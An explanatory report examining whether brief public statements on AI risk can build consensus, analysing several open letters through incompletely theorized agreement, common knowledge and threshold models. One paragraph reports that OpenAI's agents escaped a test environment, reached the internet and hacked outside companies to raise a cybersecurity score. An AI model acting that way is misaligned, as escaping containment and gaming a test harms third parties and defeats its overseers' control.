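# Can a Short Statement on AI Risk Win Scientific Consensus and Public Support Before the Technology Is Built?

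## The statements and the question they raise

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and public figures have signed a series of public texts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, some of them extremely short. In this report, a brief statement is a public text of one or a few sentences that people can sign and that states a risk or a demand without a detailed plan. Supporters hope that wording few people can object to will attract many signatures, and that many early signatures may lead governments and companies to act before the technology exists. Critics doubt this, though some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

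Most of the debate centers on four texts. The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies. It appeared about a week after the company OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies (those that build the most capable AI models of their time) published *Pacing the Frontier*.

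| Text | Date | Length | What its signers assert or ask | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | 22 March 2023 | about 590 words | That all AI labs "pause for at least 6 months the training of AI systems" stronger than GPT-4 | 31,810 people, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk |
| Statement on AI Risk, Center for AI Safety | 30 May 2023 | 22 words | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of experts and public figures, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
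| Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | 22 October 2025 | 30 words | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it | 134,015 people, including Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 28 July 2026 | 157 words, 27 of them the request | That the U.S. government back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" | More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist |

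The pause letter is too long to count as a short statement and is useful mainly as a contrast. The 2026 text falls in between, with two paragraphs of reasons followed by a one-sentence request.

The signature totals were counted at different times. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* page gives the figure for the pause letter. The institute showed 134,015 names for the 2025 statement in February 2026 and exactly the same number in June, so either people had stopped signing or the counter had stopped updating. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,324 signers by early August, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Only employees of frontier companies could sign it, so it means little that this is about a hundredth of the 2025 total.

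### What the signers fear, and how capable AI is

The signers' main worry is about systems that do not exist yet. Several leading companies have said that they intend to build superintelligence, which the October 2025 text describes as AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Many signers believe that nobody knows how to control such a system. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of AI companies, adds an argument about speed. Their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, each generation can hasten the next, and abilities may grow faster than people learn to understand or control them. A company that foresaw this might still not slow down, because its rivals would carry on, and countries face the same problem. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared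 the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Signers of the various texts fear harms ranging from mass unemployment and propaganda to the loss of civil liberties and human extinction. The computer scientist Yann LeCun disputes the premise, arguing that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves, which would remove one of the usual reasons for expecting them to resist control.

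As of late 2026 no company has built superintelligence in that sense, but AI is far more capable than it was when the first of these texts appeared. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge does not yet understand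 all the arguments in the proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

AI systems have also done things nobody asked them to do. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two outside companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the episode led OpenAI to pause its model training. *Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after the disclosure.

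It is an open question how close all this is to superintelligence. Understanding AI acknowledges that the ability to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problem in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding. The answer also depends on the definition. The press release for the 2025 statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the text beside the statement uses "essentially all". The difference matters because a ban must define what it prohibits, and a system could meet the lower bar well before the higher one. The rest of this report uses the higher one.

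### Two questions, often run together

The 2025 statement raises two separate questions: whether a short text can win wide agreement, and whether agreement that a system is safe can be a condition of building it. They are easy to confuse because the statement seeks supporters for a demand that is itself about consensus.

People who sign the 2025 statement agree that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. The "broad scientific consensus" that would help to lift the ban is a different agreement, that somebody can by then build it safely. A hundred thousand signatures, or even a million, would help to establish the first agreement but not the second. A regulator would still not know whose opinion counts, or how much dissent the word "broad" allows.

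Scientific consensus means agreement among the relevant experts that rests on shared evidence. Neither a count of signatures nor a majority in a survey establishes it. Buy-in, the other half of the 2025 condition, means acceptance by the people who must live with a decision or carry it out. The 2025 signers mention only the public, but companies and governments would have to carry out any prohibition, so their acceptance matters too.

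A dispute that broke out within a day or so of the 2025 launch shows how people talk past each other here. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement and so is a partisan, collected the exchanges in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can first declare a shared aim, so that everyone knows others care, and work out plans afterwards. Ball then conceded that he would not have objected to a flat declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was worried about the "until proven safe" part, because he could not see how existing research would go on under it. Alexander's reply defends an answer to the first question, so it does not meet Ball's deepest objection,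 which concerned the second.

Alexander's point relies on the idea of common knowledge, which recurs throughout this debate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Center for AI Safety in 2023 and the Future of Life Institute in 2025 both said their statements were meant partly to create common knowledge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave much the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

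The two questions can have different answers. A statement could win nearly everyone's signature and still contain a condition that no institution knows how to apply. A government could also require proof of safety in advance without any petition. One participant in the 2025 exchange made roughly this point to Ball, observing that societies already ban technologies they judge unsafe without giving anyone unchecked power.

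A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity, either for a fixed time or until something is settled. The pause letter called for one of at least six months. A conditional prohibition is a ban that ends only when stated conditions hold, and the 2025 statement fits that description. However, in a comment quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, Russell, who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

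### Agreement about what?

People can agree that a risk exists but disagree about its size, or agree on both and still want different responses. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* sorts three of the four texts roughly along these lines. It describes the 2023 sentence as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear schedule, and the 2025 statement as a combination of a shared opinion about risk and a call for action. This classification is sound, although the Center organised the 2023 sentence and so is not a neutral judge of how well each text succeeded.

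The texts contain very little about the size of the risk. The 2023 sentence ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could sign it, and so could someone who thinks it is one in two. Those two people would probably disagree as soon as anyone proposed a costly remedy.

Some people endorsed one statement but not another. Bill Gates signed the 22-word sentence in May 2023, although he had declined to sign the pause letter that spring because he thought asking one particular group to pause would not solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also signed in May, after complaining that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Both called the risk a global priority, but neither backed the proposed pause. The names on the four texts therefore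 should not be counted as votes for one proposition.

People can also sign the same statement for different reasons. Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the same one in 2025, probably for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a conclusion but disagree about why it is right.

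*Pacing the Frontier* is a cautious request for action. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, which can include slowing it without necessarily stopping it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees want tools for slowing down in case that ever becomes necessary. An employee could therefore sign in good conscience while expecting never to need those tools.

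In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signers fully agreed with it and said it did not think full consensus on all the difficult issues was possible. Two and a half years later, the institute made broad scientific consensus on one of the most difficult of those issues a condition for lifting a ban. These positions are consistent because broad consensus requires less agreement than full consensus, but the thirty-word statement does not specify how much less.

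### Before what?

Any demand for agreement "before development proceeds" must specify a stage, because AI development has several. Researchers first work out methods. A company then trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through computers until the system acquires its abilities. The company tests the model and releases it to customers. A government could require agreement before the research, the training or the release, and these would be very different policies.

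Some people read the 2025 statement as a rule that would apply before research begins, which is the broadest reading. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described it as a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence. In thezvi's post, the reading is much narrower, and the prohibition would cover only a project with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, while ordinary AI work would continue. The word "development" fits both readings, but Ball's worry about existing research is much stronger under the broader one.

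The pause letter was about training. It quoted OpenAI's earlier remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review "before starting to train future systems", and said that point had come. Stopping a dangerous model before training prevents it from existing, but experts must then judge a system they cannot examine, reasoning from theory or from weaker models. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to steer early on, when people know least about its effects.

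If the rule applies only before release, experts have a finished model to test, but the company's staff can already run it. The break-ins of July 2026 began during a company's internal test, so a rule about release alone would not have prevented them.

Anthropic set delays at all of these points in November 2026. It put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and it held back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. That last delay would have made little sense in 2023. "Before research" used to mean before people had worked out how to build a system. It can now also mean before a company uses a finished system to help build its successor, which it can do without releasing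 anything to the public.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in its stock-market filing would carry legal risk. But it objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Amodei's pacing proposal, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, would partly address this by having each frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models.

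## Why a shorter text gathers more signatures, and what it gives up

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a one-sentence statement. He expected it to draw broader consensus than a longer letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic and researchers feared that discussing it would hurt their careers. The Center gave a similar reason for keeping the text short in its preamble to the statement, where it wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

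Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave reporters two further reasons for keeping the statement short. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that listing 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message" for readers. He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that potential signers of a longer text "might object to small details".

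The Center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, and the Center confirmed each name by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from Chinese universities, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed too. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign. Neither did Meta's leaders, and the Center pointed out their absence in its press release. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the pause letter in March but were missing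 from the new list.

The shorter text gathered fewer signatures than the pause letter, which had more than 1,000 signers within days and eventually tens of thousands. But three chief executives of leading AI companies signed the one-sentence warning about extinction, while few employees of those companies had signed the pause letter. The share of people who agree when asked to sign would be a better measure than the total, but it can't be calculated from a public list, which leaves out those who refused.

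### Why people signed the longer letter

Brevity matters less because many people readily sign long texts they partly disagree with. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signers of the pause letter in the spring of 2023 why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers.

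Almost none of the signers consulted had much hope of a six-month pause, and several disagreed with most of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said people usually weigh up a text and sign if its sentiment matches their beliefs "on average".

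The signatories interviewed had signed mainly to get attention, though from different people. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to notice and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, believed the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed. Most of those interviewed did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears and worried more about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, fraud, lost jobs and weapons.

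Struckman and Kupiec wrote this paper for a university course, and about three quarters of the people they contacted did not reply. A more serious limit is that they set out to study signers, so they could not learn how many people had refused to sign because of a single sentence in the letter. Sam Altman, who complained that it lacked technical detail, is one known case. Meyer noticed that the one-sentence statement Altman did sign was no more detailed, though it did drop the call for a pause. How many signatures a longer text loses depends on whether more of the people asked weigh the text as a whole, as Rosman did, or refuse because of one flaw, as Altman did.

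### The arithmetic of added claims

Suppose 90% of the people asked accept any given claim, and people sign only if they accept every claim in the text. Then 90% will sign a text with one claim. If rejecting one claim makes a person neither more nor less likely to reject another, 0.9^6, or about 53%, will sign a text with six claims.

The number of signatures lost depends on how much the objections overlap. At one extreme, the same tenth of the group rejects every claim, so adding five claims to the first loses no more signatures. At the other extreme, a different tenth rejects each claim, so only 40% sign a statement with six claims.

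| Claims in the text | Same people object to everything | Objections independent | Each claim loses different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 6 | 90% | 53% | 40% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |

Among people who already have a settled view of AI risk, objections probably overlap a good deal. LeCun rejects the premise that superintelligent machines would resist control, so he would refuse to sign with or without a policy demand. Objections overlap less in a coalition drawn from several camps. The linguist Emily Bender objected to talk of extinction because she thought it drew attention from harms that companies were already causing. Altman objected to the pause, and someone who wants a permanent ban could object that six months is too short. Organisers who want a broad coalition should therefore expect results nearer the bottom of the range, and they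 have the most to gain from shortening the text.

The model is crude because it treats all claims as equally acceptable. If only half the people asked accept one of the claims, no more than half can sign, however short the text is. The Center's 2023 sentence is about 570 words shorter than the pause letter, but it also leaves out the call for a pause, which may well have mattered more to the chief executives. Comparing the two texts cannot separate these effects. *Pacing the Frontier* offers a hint that length matters less, since it is seven times as long as the Center's sentence and still attracted Anthropic's chief executive. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits its wide support partly to wording that asks for preparation and leaves open whether to slow down.

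Another assumption in the model is that one objection is enough to stop a person from signing. Suppose instead that people behave as Rosman did and tolerate one bad claim out of six. If objections are independent, 53% accept all six claims and another 35% accept exactly five, so about 89% sign, almost as many as would sign a single claim. Shortening the text adds very few signatures from people like these. It should add the most from people who expect others to hold them to every line, such as the head of a company, whom a regulator or a rival can quote years later.

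Extra content may attract signers as well as drive them away. In July 2026 a group of economists circulated *We Must Act Now*, a statement of a few sentences on AI's effects on the economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu would not sign the first version, but he signed after helping to revise it. He explained that he wholeheartedly agreed with the ending, about steering AI "in a direction that complements humans". The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes him in Noahpinion's *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)* and thinks it a good bet that Acemoglu supplied the part about steering. If so, the extra claim gained the organisers a well-known signatory. It also gave Smith one more reason not to sign, because he considers steering a bad policy.

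### Agreement without shared reasons

Some legal theorists see such agreement as more than a way to collect names. Cass Sunstein introduced the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement in a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, thinking mainly of judges. Judges on the same court may hold incompatible theories of what law is for, but they still have to decide the case. They can often agree on the result and a narrow reason for it, and leave their theories out of the opinion. Sunstein also gives the example of people who support protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, value stable ecosystems, or think a rare plant might yield a medicine. They can protect the species without settling which reason is right.

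Sunstein thought this silence had merits. It lets people with deep disagreements live together and show one another respect. It also makes losing easier to accept, since the losing side gives up one decision but can keep its whole outlook. And it leaves room for people to change their minds later.

The 2023 sentence seems to fit the pattern. McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. A machine learning researcher who worries about how systems acquire goals could sign the same sentence for a very different reason.

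Sunstein's judges, however, agree on a concrete result, which is who wins the case, and leave open the theory behind it. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, for example, but people still disagree about abortion. The drafters of constitutions often settle for this sort of agreement and leave it to whoever applies the words to work out what they require. The 2023 sentence is much closer to a constitutional phrase than to a court's ruling, because its signers left open both why extinction is a risk and what anyone should do about it. Since they did not agree on a result, Sunstein's case for agreeing on results only partly supports the sentence.

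Two years before the sentence appeared, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They hoped to bring together people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. They thought the method suits situations where action is urgent and agreement on the underlying questions is far off. They also acknowledged that such an agreement is a stopgap, which can suddenly break down when a new question divides the parties, and that people who doubt AI issues are urgent have little reason to accept it. Their warning that applies most directly to short statements is that a sloppily worded agreement may reflect no convergence on policy at all and only add to the many broad AI principles that have had little effect.

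### What "global priority" commits a signer to

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the one-sentence statement contains nothing about how to reduce the risk or who should be responsible. It calls only for making the matter a global priority, and its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war do little to clarify what that means. Governments have dealt with nuclear weapons through treaties and inspectors, and with pandemics largely by funding research and watching for outbreaks, often losing interest once an outbreak ends. A signer who wants more grants for safety research and a signer who wants international inspectors in every data center can both cite the same sentence.

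In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he supported government licences for the largest AI models. He had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the rules the European Union was drafting, then partly withdrew the threat. Signing the one-sentence statement did not oblige him to accept the European rules or to keep pressing for licences.

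Meyer concluded, cynically, that the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for the company heads, because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do later. The sentence does leave them free in that way, but Meyer's account of their motive is a guess. Altman's public support for licensing counts somewhat against it, since someone who wanted only to avoid concrete measures would not have proposed any. Hendrycks saw the signatures as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then expressed such worries only in private. On that view the signers did give something up, because they could no longer easily deny being worried.

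Vagueness can also put people off signing. Noah Smith refused to sign *We Must Act Now* mainly because he could not find a policy in it. He expected its organisers to publish specific proposals later, and he thought few people would remember which economists had signed only the first text. Signing, he wrote, would lend his name to "unknown policy proposals". So a vague statement can leave signers free to do nothing and still let others claim their support for measures they never saw. Smith is only one writer, but his reasoning would apply to almost any brief statement whose organisers plan to follow it with proposals.

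### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

A more recent text shows how much wording can broaden a coalition. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences and 69 words long. At least 80 prominent people had signed it at launch, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the total had passed 1,000 by 24 November.

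The text is short, but it contains at least seven claims:

- Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control.
- The company is racing to build such AI first.
- It uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.
- It has weakened its safety pledges.
- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.
- It is "not a safe AI company".
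- People must reject its attempt to amass power.

On the assumptions used earlier, a text making seven claims with independent objections would be signed by 48% of the people asked. Nobody has published the number who refused, so this figure can't be checked. The people who did sign hold remarkably different views, though. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, signed the same text as Guillaume Verdon, who, under the name "Beff Jezos", founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, signed, and so did Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of extinction. The philosopher Émile Torres had criticised the 2023 sentence but signed this one. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that people in the coalition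 "disagree on almost everything".

The wording helps explain how they managed it. The first claim is about what Anthropic warns of, so a signer can believe the warning and find the company reckless, or think the warning is nonsense and find the company hypocritical. The physicist Max Tegmark plainly belongs to the first group, since he urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". The psychologist Steven Pinker seems closer to the second. Only weeks earlier, in a letter that Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he had argued that doom scenarios rest on an underdeveloped idea of intelligence and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. Pinker may have signed for some other reason, but probably not out of fear of runaway superintelligence.

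People can also agree with the complaint about self-serving regulation for opposing reasons. The Center accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Someone who dislikes such bills could agree to the same words because they think Anthropic wants rules that burden its competitors. These two signers would vote opposite ways on almost any bill.

The statement is short but still specific. Its signers accused a named company of particular conduct, and outsiders can check part of the accusation, since the Center cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. (Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment.) But the signers could not agree on a remedy, as their choice of verb shows. They ask people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, which could mean declining to buy the shares, passing a law or just thinking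 less of the company. The share sale went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion. This is weak evidence about the statement's influence, because the signers had not asked anyone to stop the sale, and a text published one day earlier could hardly have stopped it.

### Can the details come later?

Defenders of brief statements accept most of this but reply, as Scott Alexander did to Dean Ball, that people can agree on an aim first and make plans later. Hendrycks told one of Meyer's colleagues that he hoped the 2023 sentence would inspire "additional thought on policies", and thezvi thinks a statement need not ask for any particular policy. Soares would have written the 2025 statement on superintelligence differently, but he signed it because he did not want small differences to keep allies apart. If the subject was taboo, as Krueger testified, somebody had to make it respectable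 before a detailed debate could begin. The Center hoped to do this by creating common knowledge of how many experts were worried.

The Center followed up within about a week by supporting proposals from critics in the AI ethics community, including legal liability for developers whose systems cause harm and a requirement that people be able to override an AI system's decisions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* presents these as measures that would reduce several risks at once. But the endorsement committed only the Center. None of the 350 signers had agreed to liability rules, and some ran companies that would have to pay damages under them.

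The weak point in this reply is that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the details, so organisers have to win it again. When they put back the claims they left out, they face the same loss of signatures that they first avoided. In the meantime, they may have gained a group of people who are on record as taking the problem seriously and who find it harder to refuse the next request.

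It is also unclear whether putting the details first works better. The pause letter specified a measure, a threshold and a minimum duration, but the companies went on training larger models. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *Statement* of June 2026 that the letter "was not heeded".

The best evidence for the defenders is that Dario Amodei signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 and *Pacing the Frontier* three years later, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the second text. That text is more specific than the first, though still only a request for tools. It is hard to know whether the 2023 signatures made the later ones easier to get, because AI had become far more capable in those three years, and OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-ins only the week before.

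## What a list of signatures changes

Most people who signed the one-sentence warning of May 2023 were probably already worried about AI. Publishing their names let other people know that, and supporters of brief statements expect much of the effect to come from this. The organisers hoped to create common knowledge, and philosophers and economists have a theory of common knowledge that suggests when a list of names should matter.

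### Private, shared and common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. If one student knows this, it is private knowledge. If every student knows it but each thinks she is the only one, the knowledge is shared, or "mutual". When a student then announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but everyone now knows that everyone knows, and knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end.

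The philosopher David Lewis published the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, used it to explain how people manage to act together. He imagined two co-workers, a man and a woman, at opposite ends of a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off and have a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Even if both hear the shout, the man will stay on the bus if he can't tell whether the woman heard. He may stay on even if he sees her look up, because she might not know that he heard, and then she would stay on too.

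Chwe calls this a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. If David Krueger was right that extinction was a taboo subject, AI researchers faced a similar problem before 2023. A researcher risked looking foolish if she raised the subject alone, but the risk was much smaller if 350 others raised it with her. She could learn from private conversations that some colleagues agreed with her, but not whether they would say so in public.

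Publicity should therefore matter as well as the names. Chwe found that popular television shows seem able to charge advertisers more per viewer than less popular ones. Companies pay extra to advertise products that people want more when others want them too, because viewers of a popular show know that many others are watching. By the same reasoning, 350 names on a front page should do more than the same names in a private letter to every minister, because a minister who reads the newspaper knows that colleagues and voters have read it too.

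A list of signatures shows only that its signers agreed to the text. The 2023 signers let one another know that they were worried, which is enough for a researcher deciding whether to speak up. But they did not promise to slow down, and a company deciding whether to do so needs to know that its rivals will too.

### Hidden opinions and thresholds

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, and so many hide it that the government seems unshakeable. A slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can then cause support for the government to collapse. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and Kuran argued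 that the people who brought them down had misled even themselves about their chances of success.

If researchers were hiding their worries in the same way, their silence before 2023 was poor evidence that they had none. But where worry about extinction is the respectable view, doubters have the same reason to keep quiet.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), explains how hidden opinions can stay hidden or come out all at once. It defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter illustrated the idea with a riot but meant it to cover any yes-or-no decision whose drawbacks depend on how many others join in. For example, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike than tenured teachers. Geoffrey Hinton in effect lowered his own threshold by leaving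 Google.

Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to voice a worry, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1. Those two prompt the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. The person with a threshold of 0 still speaks, but nobody is willing to speak second, so the other 99 stay silent.

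Granovetter also wrote this as an equation. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose thresholds are *x* or lower, and let *r* be the share who have spoken so far. In the next round the share will be *F*(*r*), so the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the altered group, the equation holds at 1% and at 100%. People who wait and watch one another get stuck at 1%, although each would speak if the rest did.

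Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals think from what a group does. His warning applies to long lists of signatures as well as to silence. In the press release for the 2025 statement, Hardin wrote that the statement and a poll reflected "a growing global consensus". A list can grow because people change their minds or because people who already agreed now feel safe enough to say so. Some may also sign mainly because others have.

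### Publishing the names together

Organisers can get past a gap in the thresholds by collecting names privately and publishing them together. In the altered group, they need only the person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2. Each person with threshold 2 signs alongside two others, which meets their threshold. The person with threshold 3 then sees three speakers and joins, and everyone else follows.

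The advantage is even larger in a group of 100 people who each have a threshold of 50. If they wait for one another, nobody ever speaks. But if each person privately promises to sign provided at least 50 others do, an organiser can publish all 100 names at once.

The Center did something like this in 2023 when it approached a few prominent experts and then released more than 350 names on one day. The organisers of another one-sentence statement, which supports a ban on superintelligence, recommend explicit conditions. Their essay *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, written partly by a blogger called Ishual, suggests that hesitant researchers agree to sign once a certain number of their peers have. A reader replied that he had been circulating the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement in secret, and that its organisers seemed to have secured some of the major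 names before it reached him.

Granovetter's example probably exaggerates how easily people get stuck. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. Someone who happens to speak up before the usual number of others have can prompt the next person to join. Chwe found in the 1990s that models like Granovetter's overstate the fragility of collective action when people can tell one another their thresholds. Researchers in a small field talk to one another, so some of them might have come forward together without a formal list.

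Some experimental evidence supports the basic mechanism. In *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game*, participants decided whether to contribute to something that would benefit their group if enough of them paid in. They were more likely to contribute when the number of contributors needed was common knowledge than when each person knew it privately, apparently because they could be more certain what the others would do. Unlike these players, however, people who sign a statement about AI may not know what their contribution means or what they stand to gain.

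Fear of standing alone also explains only some refusals. Ishual and colleagues approached people who had worked on AI safety, mostly outside the frontier companies, and some declined although they agreed that a ban would be desirable. Some of them did not want to put themselves forward, and a longer list might change that. Others thought a term was ambiguous, preferred their own wording or wanted to save their political influence for later. More names would do little to persuade someone who objects to the wording. Another commenter advised the organisers to ask researchers what they would sign before drafting anything, and the reader who had circulated the 2025 statement was replying to that advice.

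### The dispute over signing without a plan

In Granovetter's model, everyone knows what they would be joining. Dean Ball complained in October 2025, in effect, that people who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* didn't know what they were supporting. He argued that stopping everyone on earth from building superintelligence would take some form of global coordination, and he feared this would mean an organization with almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser at the White House, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

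The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Scott Alexander that the shared aim should be declared first. He objected that Ball and Krishnan had offered only two choices, a race to superintelligence or a global authority with unchecked power. He argued that people can make their opposition to the race commonly known without endorsing such an authority. He also thought the policy would have few drawbacks for now. The statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own view a sensible version would hardly affect AI development in that time. This argument weakens as superintelligence gets closer.

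Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, compared the statement to the campaign against child labour. He argued that people rightly called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

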